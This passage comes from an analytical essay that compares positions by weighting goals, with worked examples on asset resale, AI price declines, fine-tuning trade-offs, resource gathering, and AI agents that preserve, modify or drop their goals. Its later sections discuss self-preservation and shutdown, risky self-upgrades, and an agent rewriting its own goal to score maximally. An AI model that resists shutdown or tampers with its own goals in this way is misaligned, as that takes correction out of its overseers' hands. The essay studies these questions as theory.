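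The 35 percent figure is only an approximation of ρ, and is probably too high. It leaves out the overhead costs of the sale, which take 5 to 10 percent of the proceeds, and it ignores delay. If the sale takes a year and the owner discounts each week by γ = 0.99, the 35 percent is worth only about 21 percent to her at the start, and with g = 0.5 the threshold rises from 0.39 to 0.44. Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026) argue in *Intangible Asset Specificity* that the data's recovery rates for intangible assets such as patents are also too high, because the sale values include assets that never appeared on the balance sheet. That is a reason not to use the data for intangibles, but it does not affect the figure for plant and equipment.

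### Mining chips and graphics processors

Computer chips offer a sharper contrast than machine tools. The bitcoin network rewards whoever first finds a number that passes a certain test, and the only known way to find one is to make an enormous number of guesses. Miners use chips whose circuits are built to check these guesses. Such a chip makes thousands of times more guesses per unit of electricity than a graphics processor, but it can do nothing else. A graphics processor is programmable, so it can draw video games, simulate the weather or train a neural network.

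The graphics processor scores practically 0 on bitcoin mining, so it is not general in the sense of scoring g on every task. Let w be the weight on mining, with the rest on tasks that suit graphics processors. If the better chip scores 1 on each task and neither chip has any resale value, the ranking reverses at w = 1/2. This threshold partly reflects the choice of scale, which treats success at mining as equal in value to success at the other tasks.

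Resale moves the threshold towards the chip that holds its price worse. Suppose the two chips cost the same and an owner can sell either to buy part of the other. If the mining chip recovers ρ of its price and the graphics processor recovers r, then

power of the mining chip = w + (1 − w) × ρ

power of the graphics processor = w × r + (1 − w)

The two are equal at w = (1 − ρ)/(2 − ρ − r). If the mining chip recovers 10 percent and the graphics processor 60 percent, the mining chip leads only if mining has more than 69 percent of the weight. If both recover 60 percent, the threshold is 50 percent.

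Both rates are assumptions, and the one for mining chips can change quickly because almost all the buyers of used mining chips are other miners. An owner who loses interest in bitcoin while mining is profitable can sell to one of them at a good price, but if mining becomes unprofitable for everyone, she has almost nobody to sell to. A single value of ρ can't represent both cases. The higher resale value applies when power is averaged over the holder's possible goals while everyone else's wishes stay the same, and the lower one applies when it is uncertain whether the task will remain worth doing at all.

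Most equipment seems less exposed than this. Ramey and Shapiro found that buyers outside the aerospace industry bought three quarters of the equipment from the three plants, although aerospace companies bought the other quarter, about thirty times their share of national equipment spending. Kermani and Ma estimate that recovery rates rise by only 1.5 percentage points when an industry's sales growth is 10 percentage points higher.

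A bitcoin mining site is less specialised than the chips inside it. Amir (2026) reports in *A top data center provider is spending $500 million* that the data centre developer AiOnX is paying $500 million for a major stake in Genesis Digital Assets, a bitcoin miner. AiOnX plans to convert the miner's sites into AI centres for large cloud providers. The mining chips cannot do AI work, but a site can contribute its land, its buildings and above all its power connection, because AI computing, like mining, needs large amounts of electricity.

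The site is therefore another bundle of features, like the wind tunnel. Suppose the chips make up half of its value and the power connection, land and buildings the other half. If the chips are worthless for other purposes and the rest keeps its full value, ρ for the whole site is 0.5. Against a general alternative with g = 0.5, the threshold weight on mining is 0.50 for the chips alone and 0.33 for the site. The recovery is lower if the buildings need refitting. It can't be calculated from the $500 million, because AiOnX is buying into a whole company and the price doesn't list the power connection separately.

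The opposite can be true of old factories, where the tools outlast the buildings. None of the aerospace companies had sold a building when Ramey and Shapiro wrote. Bringing an old plant up to current environmental standards often costs more than it would sell for, so many owners demolish it.

### A machine that can only destroy

A machine that can flatten a city and has no other use scores 1 on one goal and 0 on all the rest. If flattening the city has a weight of 0.01, any general tool with a g above 0.01 counts as more powerful, and that might include a decent set of spanners. Most people would call this absurd. A similar objection concerns an imagined AI system that is superhumanly good at one pointless project, such as filling the world with paperclips, and would never do anything else. This system seems extremely powerful although it serves only one goal.

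Someone who averages over goals can answer that the first machine serves more goals than it seems to, because its owner can make threats, and other people will give up a great deal to keep their city. Let t be the average score that the owner can reach on her other goals by threatening to use the machine. The machine's power is then w + (1 − w) × t. This is the resale formula with t in place of ρg, because a threat is a kind of sale in which the owner is paid to leave the machine off. With w = 0.01 and g = 0.5, the machine ranks higher once t exceeds about 0.495.

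This answer works only if people know about the machine, believe the owner would use it, and trust her to hold back if they pay. It fails if the machine is secret or fires automatically whatever anyone offers.

The objection about the paperclip system needs a different answer, because that system's goal is narrow but its abilities are not. To fill the world with paperclips against human opposition, it would have to be very good at planning, engineering and persuasion. Averaging over goals keeps those abilities fixed and measures how well they would serve other goals. They would serve most goals extremely well, so the system scores high even though it will only ever pursue one. This reasoning does not apply to the city-flattening machine, whose abilities really are narrow, or to a system whose skills worked only for making paperclips, though such a system would be much easier to stop.

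Averaging may also be inappropriate here, since people average over goals when they do not know which goal an agent has. If a machine is already set to destroy the city, its goal is known and should get all the weight, so the machine scores 1. On this view, the objection is one more reversal caused by changing the weighting of goals. People who call the machine powerful are considering the goal it will carry out, while the formula averaged over goals that an unknown owner might have.

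Even so, the secret weapon seems powerful in storage, before anyone knows whether its owner will use it, because it could greatly affect other people. Suppose a thousand residents each have a power of 0.6, and using the weapon would reduce this to 0. The weapon adds very little to the owner's ability to achieve her own goals, but it lets her take away 600 units of other people's power. An averager can report both the owner's own power and the loss she could cause to everyone else's, but reporting the loss means conceding that the ability to achieve a wide range of goals is only part of what people mean by power.

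## Keeping a resource against spending it

Money can serve almost any purpose until its owner spends it. Afterwards she has only what she bought, and often she can't reverse the exchange. But some goals require spending soon, and the case for keeping the money weakens as those goals get more weight.

### Take or Wait

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) describes a choice he calls Take or Wait. An agent knows that a series of prizes is coming, one each day. It can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or let it go and wait for the next. Gallow assumes that we know nothing about what the agent wants, so he treats its desire for each prize as an independent random draw from the same distribution. If there are n prizes, today's is its favourite with probability 1/n. An agent facing ten prizes therefore waits nine times out of ten.

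This result holds under two rival theories of how a rational agent makes a series of choices. A resolute agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, and only one of the ten plans takes today's prize. A sophisticated agent works out what it would choose later and compares that with today's prize, so it takes today's prize only if it beats all nine others.

Gallow asks what the agent is likely to do. To compare power, we compare having taken today's prize with having let it go while the other n − 1 are still to come. For a patient agent, this is the earlier comparison of shutdown with n − 1 places to stay, because a prize that ends the game is a single outcome that the agent can't leave. If a goal that values only today's prize has weight w and the remaining weight is on independent uniform goals, having taken the prize is the more powerful position once w exceeds 1/7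 for three prizes or 2/7 for ten. As with shutdown, most goals favour taking the prize only above a higher weight, which is 4/9 for ten prizes.

Impatience can favour taking today's prize over waiting even if all the weight stays on independent uniform goals. If there are three prizes and each day's delay multiplies a prize's value by γ, waiting has an average value of γ/2 + γ³/6. This is less than the average of 1/2 for today's prize when γ is below about 0.82.

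Gallow warns that a preference for having more choices later is not a preference for staying alive. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same two options again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to take the safe option, at least if it is resolute, even though each round has a one-in-six chance of killing it. Gallow also notes that having more options can make choosing take longer, and that other people may resent someone who has more options than they do.

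### A quart of milk

In another of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no use for advanced technology or a hoard of resources, and acquiring them would only delay the delivery. An upgrade that takes the agent out of service for a while would also delay it.

Whether gathering resources is worthwhile depends on how much the agent has to deliver. Suppose it can deliver a quart on foot in 20 minutes, or first work for an hour to buy a bicycle that cuts each delivery to 10 minutes. A single quart arrives after 20 minutes on foot or 70 minutes with the bicycle. For six quarts, both methods take two hours. For a hundred, the bicycle takes less than 18 hours, including the hour of work, while walking takes more than 33.

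Suppose the agent wants either one quart or a hundred. Setting off at once saves 50 minutes if it wants one quart, and getting the bicycle saves 940 minutes if it wants a hundred. If power is the average number of minutes saved, setting off at once is better only when the single quart has more than about 95 percent of the weight. If power depends only on which method finishes first, the threshold is 50 percent.

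### Buying AI work while prices fall

The price of work done by AI models gives a real example. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, falls about 13-fold a year. It summarises *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI that covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science, for instance, fell from about $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 less than 18 months later.

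Suppose two accounts hold the same amount of money for buying AI work. The owner of the first has to spend it all today, and the owner of the second can't spend any of it for a year. Let u be the weight on goals that expire within the year, with the rest on goals that will be just as worth pursuing in a year.

One way to score the accounts is to give each goal a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most that either account could do for it. On an expiring goal, spending now scores 1 and holding scores 0. On a lasting goal, holding scores 1 and spending now scores 1/13, because the money buys only a thirteenth as much work. Then

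power of spending now = u × 1 + (1 − u) × 1/13

power of holding = u × 0 + (1 − u) × 1

The two are equal when 13u = 12(1 − u), so spending now wins above u = 12/25, or 48 percent.

Another way is to count units of work, where one unit is what the money buys today. Spending now gets one unit whatever the goal. Holding gets nothing for an expiring goal and 13 units for a lasting one:

power of spending now = u × 1 + (1 − u) × 1 = 1

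power of holding = u × 0 + (1 − u) × 13

Spending now wins only above u = 12/13, or 92 percent.

If u is 70 percent, spending now leads 0.72 to 0.30 in the first calculation and trails 1 to 3.9 in the second. The only difference is that the second multiplies both accounts' scores on lasting goals by 13, which has the same effect as giving those goals 13 times the weight. The odds at the threshold therefore rise from 12:13 to 12:1.

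The better scale depends on how much a goal benefits from extra work. Someone with a huge archive to translate gets 13 times as many pages from 13 times as much work, so counting units makes sense. But if a person has only one question, and today's budget can answer it, the other 12 units add nothing. If all goals are like that, spending now dominates, however fast prices fall. Many goals lie between these extremes. If the value of work grows with its square root, for example, 13 units are worth about 3.6 times as much as one, and the threshold is 72 percent.

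How fast prices fall is also uncertain. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition drives the price down. They also caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

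Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracks the posted prices of models at all quality levels and finds a much slower decline. Zhu estimates that the price per token (a small piece of text), adjusted for the models' capability, fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent.

| Annual fall in price | Threshold on the 0-to-1 scale | Threshold in units of work |
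|---|---|---|
| 75-fold (newly reached score) | 50% | 99% |
| 13-fold (overall estimate) | 48% | 92% |
| 4.7-fold (two years later) | 44% | 79% |
| 1.7-fold (Zhu) | 29% | 40% |

The first threshold cannot exceed 50 percent, and any price fall of more than about fivefold brings it close to that limit. The dispute about prices therefore matters most to people who count units of work. Zhu cites an intermediate estimate from *The Price of Progress* (2025) that prices fall by a factor of five to ten each year, which puts the second threshold between 80 and 90 percent.

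Roodman's figure suits the two accounts better, because their owners can switch to whichever model does the job most cheaply. Zhu's index measures the general level of prices, including those of models such a buyer would avoid. It also measures the price of tokens, and models differ in how many tokens they need for a task. Zhu's data on completed tasks do not establish a decline in their quality-adjusted price. But those data include only 14 of the 87 models that define the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, and Zhu says they cannot be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

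An annual average can mislead a buyer who plans to wait less than a year. In Zhu's index, two months account for half the total decline, because quality-adjusted prices drop when new models go on sale. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, so waiting those six months would have gained the buyer nothing by that measure.

Few people hold money in either of these accounts. An ordinary bank balance lets its owner spend today or wait a year, so it dominates both of them. The reversal appears once she has to commit before she knows which goal she will have.

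### Gathering before using

An agent can also add to its resources before it uses them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models this choice to examine whether a powerful AI system would leave people alone. The model's world consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and some actions produce new resources. The agent's goal assigns a value to the final state of each region, and the agent follows a plan that maximizes the total.

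Some plans pay for themselves, as when solar panels return more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a "cheap lunch". They prove three results about an agent that can carry one out in some region:

- If the agent doesn't care what happens in the region, and the cheap lunch needs only resources that some best plan leaves idle, then at least one best plan gathers resources there.
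- If those resources would also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, every best plan gathers resources there.
- The same is true if the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in the region.

Their example is a world made of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to flip a bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, but it gives more weight to bits in some regions than in others. If the bits in one region have zero weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere, every best plan burns all the bits in that region or all but one.

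Gathering resources first looks so attractive here partly because the model doesn't penalize delay. A plan's value depends only on the final state, and the agent can take as many steps as it likes. The agent that wants milk soon fits the model only if the final state records when the milk arrived. Tarsney also objects that the model relies on detailed assumptions about how regions change and how resources grow, so it offers limited support for a claim about a wide range of situations.

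The results describe what an agent with a known goal will do, and they do not imply that burning a bit increases the agent's power. An agent with an intact bit can burn it at any time and reach the same position as an agent that has already burned its bit and holds the energy. The second agent can't restore its bit, which matters under any goal that values the bit. So when delay has no downside, having the intact bit dominates having the energy.

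A deadline can make an agent that has already burned its bit for energy more powerful than one that has kept it. Suppose neither agent has any other energy, and the goal is to flip a bit in another region at the next step, which only the agent that has burned its bit can do. If this goal and the goal of keeping the original bit each score 1 for success and 0 for failure, the agent with the energy is more powerful when the urgent goal has more than half the weight. Urgency therefore favours an agent that gathered resources earlier, but it is a reason against starting to gather them now.

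### Waiting to learn

Economists studied a related problem in decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry (1974) showed that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits can lead to the wrong decision when a project is irreversible and people will later learn more about its effects. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the argument in a two-period model.

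Suppose a community can mine a valley now, next year or never. The mine earns 10 each year it operates. Next year the community will learn how much it values the valley wild, which will be 30 with probability q and otherwise nothing. Once mining starts, the wilderness is gone.

| | Wild valley turns out to be worth 30 | Wild valley turns out to be worth nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mine now | 20 | 20 |
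| Wait, then choose | 30 | 10 |

Waiting gains 10 in the first case and loses 10 in the second, so waiting is better when q is above 1/2. This is the threshold formula again, with q as the weight on goals that favour the wild valley.

A planner who considers only mining now or never mining compares 20 with 30q, and mines unless q is above 2/3. She is wrong to mine when q is between 1/2 and 2/3. At q = 0.6, she values the untouched valley at 18, but it is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 22 to a community that will choose once it knows more. The measures of power in the earlier sections also allow for later choice, whereas the planner averages first and then picks the best option.

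Economists call the difference of 4 the quasi-option value, the value of being able to learn before choosing. If the community will learn nothing by next year, waiting is worth only 18 and the community should mine at once. The OECD lists three conditions for a quasi-option value: irreversibility, uncertainty and an opportunity to gather information.

Acting now can be better than waiting even when the quasi-option value is positive. Traeger shows that a project should go ahead now if doing it now is better than never doing it by more than the quasi-option value plus a second term, the value of being able to do it later without learning anything. At q = 0.4, the quasi-option value is 6 and the second term is 0. Mining now is better than never mining by 20 − 12 = 8, so the community should mine now.

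Investment theorists use the term "option value" for a different quantity, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the two ideas are related. As Traeger explains, the investors' version measures how much the chance to postpone adds to the value of the better choice between acting now and never acting. In the valley, that is 22 − 20 = 2 when q is 0.6 and 0 when q is 0.4, compared with quasi-option values of 4 and 6. Only the investors' figure can be read as what the community gains from being allowed to wait.

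If the damage can be repaired, the threshold on q changes. Suppose the community could restore the valley next year at a cost of 15. If people value the wilderness, mining now and restoring would give 10 + 30 − 15 = 25, so waiting would lead by only 5 and the threshold would rise to 2/3. At a restoration cost of 5, mining now would give 35 against 30 if people value the wilderness and 20 against 10 otherwise. It would then dominate waiting, just as a specialised machine dominates a general one if its owner can sell it at full price.

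### Infants and adults

An infant might still become a surgeon, a violinist or a farmer, but she can hardly do anything for herself. By thirty, a surgeon has given up most of the other lives she could have led. Power therefore can't be the number of futures still open, or people would be most powerful at birth and lose power with every decision.

Part of the explanation is that an infant has many possible futures, but her parents, her teachers and chance will mostly determine which one she gets. Tarsney's standard counts only what an agent can bring about through its own choices. By that standard, a newborn has few options, though the people who care for her may have many on her behalf.

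Delay matters too, even if the infant will eventually get whichever career she wants. Suppose she can choose from a hundred careers, all twenty years away, while an adult can start any of five today. Under independent uniform goals, the best of a hundred careers has an average value of 0.99 and the best of five 0.83. With a discount rate of 0.97 a year, the twenty-year wait reduces the infant's score to 0.54, so the adult has more power despite having a twentieth of the options. Giving the infant a thousand more careers would not change this, because her score could never rise above 0.544.

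The ranking can still reverse if enough weight falls on a goal that the adult can no longer achieve, such as becoming a ballet dancer. The infant scores 0.54 on that goal and the adult 0. If the remaining weight stays on independent uniform goals, the infant is more powerful when the ballet goal has more than about 35 percent of the weight. If the infant has only an even chance of getting the career she wants, and gets nothing otherwise, the threshold rises to about 67 percent. The infant's advantage in these cases comes from one particular career that closes early, and the other ninety-nine add very little.

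## Running unchanged against self-modifying

Training as a surgeon changes what a woman can do and may also change what she wants. An AI system could undergo either change without the other. New abilities fit directly into the weighted sum because they raise the system's scores on some goals and lower them on others. New goals are harder to include because someone has to decide whether to score the result by the old goals or the new ones.

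### Gaining one ability at the expense of others

Suppose an agent scores 0.5 on each of four goals and can modify itself to score 0.95 on the first and 0.2 on the other three. It gains 0.45 on the first goal and loses 0.3 on each of the others, so the change makes it more powerful only if the first goal's weight exceeds 0.3/(0.45 + 0.3) = 0.4. With equal weights of 0.25, the modified agent averages about 0.39, compared with 0.50 for the unchanged agent.

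Developers face this trade-off when they fine-tune a language model, which means training a finished model further on examples of one kind of task. The model usually gets better at the task but forgets some of what it could do before. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 fine-tuned models with their originals. It also tests a combination in which the fine-tuned model answers a question first and the original reads that answer before giving its own. The table shows average scores in percent for eight pairs of models in coding and eight in mathematics.

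| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| General ability of the coding models (five tests) | 83.0 | 60.4 | 81.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| General ability of the mathematics models (two tests) | 81.0 | 51.5 | 78.7 |

Fine-tuning a model on coding raises its score on coding problems by 35.4 percentage points but lowers its score by an average of 22.6 points on the general tests, which cover skills such as following instructions, answering questions about a text and planning. The fine-tuned model is therefore more powerful than the unchanged one only if coding has more than 39 percent of the weight. For fine-tuning on mathematics, the threshold is 40 percent. Both thresholds assume that a percentage point is equally valuable on every test, which is itself a choice of weights.

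The combination changes the thresholds a great deal. It beats the original model once coding has about 4 percent of the weight, or mathematics about 5 percent. The fine-tuned model beats the combination only if coding has more than 91 percent, or mathematics more than 93 percent. But two models have to answer every question, so a fixed budget covers fewer questions.

An agent can also gain from a specialist without modifying itself. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to estimate nutrients from descriptions of meals, then gave its answers to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a strong and much larger commercial model. Gemini's average error fell from 17.44 to 14.08, and the pair did better than either model alone.

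Many goals need several abilities at once, though the four-goal example treats abilities as separate. In one of the tests, each question set a mathematics problem and restricted the form of the answer, for instance to lowercase letters. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct solutions from 40.6 to 65.0 percent but lowered the share of answers in the required form from 50.1 to 21.3 percent. If the two kinds of success were independent, the original models would achieve both about 20 percent of the time and the fine-tuned models about 14 percent. The original models would then do better on a goal that needs both abilities, even though the fine-tuned models were trained for mathematics.

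Further training can even weaken a model in the subject it is trained on. *The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026) describes a model that went through several rounds of fine-tuning on textbook material. A score for how closely its open-ended answers matched reference answers rose from 0.292 to 0.506, but its accuracy on objective questions fell from 70.86 to 67.92 percent. In machine learning, the subject with the most training examples, accuracy fell by 4.1 points. In a weighted average of the two measures, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the fine-tuned model ranks higher whenever the matching score has more than about 12 percent of the weight. But the matching score arguably deserves almost no weight of its own, because matching a textbook's wording is useful mainly as a sign of knowing the subject, and the drop in accuracy suggests that the model knew it less well.

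Better training methods may remove most of the trade-off. The method in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) adjusts how far each training step moves the model (the learning rate) based on the model's current prediction error. It reduced forgetting by 93 percent on average while keeping accuracy on the new task competitive with ordinary fine-tuning. The same reduction would cut the coding models' average loss from 22.6 points to 1.6, and the threshold from 39 percent to about 4 percent.

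*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning gave the best results on the target task but severely reduced general ability. Existing gentler methods usually protected general ability but gave up much of the gain on the target task. None of these methods is better than the others on both counts, so a developer who picks one is also deciding how much the target task matters.

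### Time out of service

An upgrade can improve every ability and still reduce power if the agent has to stop working during it. Suppose an agent produces 1 unit of work a month, and a two-month upgrade would raise this to 1.44. The agent would then produce 14.4 units in the remaining ten months of the year, compared with 12 in a full year without the upgrade. But any goal due during the upgrade would get no work.

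Let u be the weight on goals due during the upgrade, with the rest on goals that depend on the year's total. If running unchanged scores 1 on every goal, then

power of upgrading = u × 0 + (1 − u) × 1.2

This is less than 1 when u is above 1/6. If the upgrade multiplies the total by k, the threshold for u is 1 − 1/k. The same formula gave 12/13 for holding money while AI prices fall 13-fold.

Goals due soon after the upgrade also suffer, because the agent needs time to catch up. By the end of the fourth month, the upgraded agent has produced 2.88 units and the unchanged one 4, and the upgraded agent pulls ahead only after about six and a half months. If deadlines are spread evenly over the year, the upgraded agent has produced on average only 77 percent as much as the unchanged agent when a deadline arrives. Upgrading is therefore worse under this weighting, even though it raises the year's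 output by a fifth.

Software can often avoid this downtime, because a copy of the old version can keep working while its owners train the new one. If they have computing power to spare and the new version is at least as good at everything, upgrading dominates. If they have to take computing power from the working copy, it runs more slowly during training, so they still lose some work.

### Upgrades with uncertain results

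Gallow suggests that cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance, since an agent can't easily predict the choices it will make once it is smarter. He proves that an agent is more likely to choose an option the less that option leaves to chance, if the agent's desires for outcomes are independent draws from the same bell curve and its options lead to separate outcomes. The value of an option that could lead to many outcomes is an average over good and bad ones, so such an option is seldom the best available.

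Uncertainty reduces POWER in a similar way. Under independent uniform goals, an agent that can choose either of two outcomes has an average score of 2/3 (0.667). If an upgrade leaves it with two options, but each is now a coin toss between two new outcomes, its average score falls to 0.617, even though four outcomes are now possible. A third option of the same kind would raise the average to 0.675, slightly above the original score.

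The gamble may also destroy the agent, as in Gallow's game of Russian roulette. Some plans that make playing attractive to an agent with random desires are very dangerous. An agent that plans to play four rounds and then stop has a 52 percent chance of dying before it finishes. Gallow also says that a sophisticated agent is more likely than a resolute one to take the safe option at the start.

A risky upgrade can be attractive in the same way, because an agent that survives it has more choices. Suppose an agent that declines the upgrade has one place to stay. An agent that accepts it has a one-in-six chance of being destroyed and otherwise gets a choice of two places. If destruction is an outcome with its own independent uniform value, then

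power of declining = 1/2

power of accepting = 1/6 × 1/2 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 0.639

Accepting is more powerful unless death is certain, because these goals are as likely to favour destruction as anything else. If every goal instead gives destruction a value of 0, accepting scores 0.556 and is still more powerful. It would become less powerful only if the risk of death rose above one in four.

Under a goal of staying alive, whatever else happens, declining to self-modify scores 1 and self-modifying scores 5/6. If destruction has a value of 0 under the other goals, declining becomes more powerful once the survival goal has more than 25 percent of the weight. If destruction is valued like any other outcome under those goals, the threshold is 45 percent.

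### Keeping desires or changing them

POWER can't represent a change of goals, because its definition assumes that an agent always pursues the reward function it starts with. To compare keeping a goal with changing it, we have to treat the agent's later goals as part of its position.

In a small model of Gallow's, an agent first decides whether to keep or change its desires and then chooses between two results, a and b. There are four possible worlds: keep and get a, keep and get b, change and get a, change and get b. The agent can't reach the fourth, because if it changes its desires, the new ones will make it choose a.

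An agent that keeps its desires will get whichever of the first two worlds it prefers, so it should change its desires only if it prefers "change and get a" to both. If its desires for the worlds are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each of these three worlds is equally likely to be its favourite. Changing is therefore the better choice with probability 1/3, and keeping with probability 2/3.

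In the model, an agent can have desires about its own desires. If it cares only about getting a or b, half of the possible goals rank a higher, and these are served equally well whether the agent keeps or modifies its desires. The other half rank b higher and are better served by keeping them, so keeping dominates.

In the version with four worlds, the ranking can reverse. Under independent uniform goals, keeping its current desires scores the agent 2/3 and changing them scores 1/2, the same scores as the right state and the shutdown state. Changing moves ahead once a goal that values only "change and get a" has more than 1/7 of the weight. If the agent can't predict its new desires, and they are equally likely to choose a or b, changing still scores 1/2 on average, but the share of goals that favour keeping rises from 67 to 71 percent because the outcome of changing is now uncertain.

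### When a goal is best served by giving it up

Gallow does not think agents always have reason to keep their desires. In one of his examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button changes its goal to pressing the right one as often as possible, and pressing the right button changes its goal back.

Suppose the agent can press nine times. If it always acts on its current goal, it alternates between the buttons and presses left five times. If it refuses to change its goal, it never presses left, because it can keep its goal only by pressing nothing or by pressing the right-hand button, which would give it the goal it already has.

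The comparison depends on which goal we use. If the agent always pressed right, it would keep its goal and make nine right presses, whereas an agent that alternates makes only four.

| Goal used for scoring | Alternate, changing goals | Always press right, keeping the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Left presses (original goal) | 5 | 0 |
| Right presses (goal after the first left press) | 4 | 9 |

Changing goals leads keeping the original goal by 5 under the original goal, which the agent wants to keep, but trails by 5 under the new one. The ranking therefore reverses at a threshold weight of 1/2.

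Dealings with other agents give more realistic cases. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes an agent that changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts, which may make deals easier. Suppose a seller offers the agent goods worth 10 and asks for a payment of 6 after delivery. If the agent cares only about goods and money, it will keep both once the goods arrive. A seller who can foresee this will refuse, and the agent gets 0. If the agent first modifies itself to want to keep its promises, and the seller can tell, it gets the goods and pays 6, which is worth 4 by its original goal.

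A threat can work in the same way. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an AI system that wants to maximise the number of paperclips and faces a demand to replace this goal with preserving ecosystems. The system expects more paperclips to exist if it obeys than if it refuses, so it rewrites its goal.

### Whose goals should do the scoring

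*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that the effects of self-modification depend heavily on the standard an agent uses to judge its own future. In one example, an AI system's goal is to win chess games through a text interface, but a bug lets it type a command that replaces this goal with one that gives every situation a value of 1.

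They consider three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment. For this agent, typing the command is optimal, because nothing can score higher than 1.
- An ignorant agent uses its current goal but assumes that its current way of choosing will continue whatever it does to itself. It is indifferent to the command, so it might damage itself by accident.
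- A realistic agent also uses its current goal, but predicts what its modified self will do. It leaves the command alone because its later self would have no reason to play well.

Suppose the system wins 70 percent of its games now and would win 5 percent after the change. These win rates are invented.

| Standard | Unchanged | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Both scored by the old goal | 0.70 | 0.05 |
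| Both scored by the new goal | 1 | 1 |
| Each scored by the goal it has | 0.70 | 1 |

The modified system comes out ahead only in the last row, which measures the two systems against different goals. A goal weighting counts the same goals for both positions, so the last row does not show a reversal caused by changing the weighting. If we put any weight on winning, however small, and the rest on the new goal, the unchanged system leads because it is better at winning and no worse at anything else.

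Scoring each agent by its own goals would also make power far too easy to obtain. An agent could get the maximum score by learning to want whatever was going to happen, like a prisoner who wants only to be in her cell.

But the old goals are not always the right standard either. A five-year-old who wants only sweets and cartoons would count most of her education as a loss. If power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, her present wishes should get only a small part of the weight, with the rest spread over the many other goals she might come to have. Education then scores well because it helps with most of those goals, including some she would reject at five.

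The two-button case shows why the realistic agent can't be a complete model of goal preservation. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version of itself will serve the original goal as well as the original would have. But they assume that the agent chooses its outward action and its next goal separately, so it could press the left button and go on wanting to press it. They also assume that the environment can't respond to changes inside the agent, which rules out the seller who makes a deal only with an agent that wants to keep its promises. If either assumption fails, giving up its original goal can be the best way for an agent to achieve that goal.

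### Whether it is irrational to drop a goal

Many writers on AI risk argue that a rational agent will tend to protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal it still has. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject this argument. They distinguish means-rationality, which concerns adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which concerns having good reasons for the end. The argument relies only on means-rationality. But they say that abandoning a goal never involves failing to take the required means to a goal the agent has.

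In a discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the forum LessWrong, a critic simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She paints on the first day without pressing the button, and on the second she no longer wants a blue wall, so on the paper's account she is never irrational. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that she must keep the goal to finish it.

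The critic quotes a passage from the paper that already addresses this reply. According to the passage, people normally should not deprive themselves of means they will need later, but there is an exception when the means is the goal itself. When the wall goes unpainted, Marian no longer has the goal of a blue wall, so she has not failed at any goal she has.

The two sides seem to have different goals in mind. If Marian's goal is that the wall should be blue, losing that goal defeats it, but if her goal is never to fail at something she currently wants, ceasing to want a blue wall is as good a solution as painting it. Suppose pressing the button takes effort, which subtracts 0.1 from her score on either goal.

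| Goal | Press the button | Let the goal lapse |
|---|---|---|
| The wall is blue | 0.9 | 0 |
| Never fail at a current goal | 0.9 | 1 |

Letting the goal lapse is more powerful only if the second kind of goal has more than 90 percent of the weight. The critic's reply is convincing for goals about the state of the world, which include most of the goals people worry an AI system might have.

Another commenter puts the distinction in mathematical terms. An agent might add up the value of future states using its current values or the values it will have when each state arrives. The commenter argues that the second kind of agent would want to adopt goals that are very easy to achieve. Everitt and colleagues had proved the same about their hedonistic agents. Southan answers that the paper does not predict what agents will do and claims only that rationality does not forbid dropping a goal.

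Southan also accepts that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. The paper is therefore compatible with ranking an agent that keeps its goal above one that drops it, as long as both are scored by the old goal. But Southan disputes that a rational agent has to act on that ranking.

An agent may also have several goals with different weights. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that staying in operation may help with one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want, so we can't predict what the agent will do without knowing its goals and their weights.

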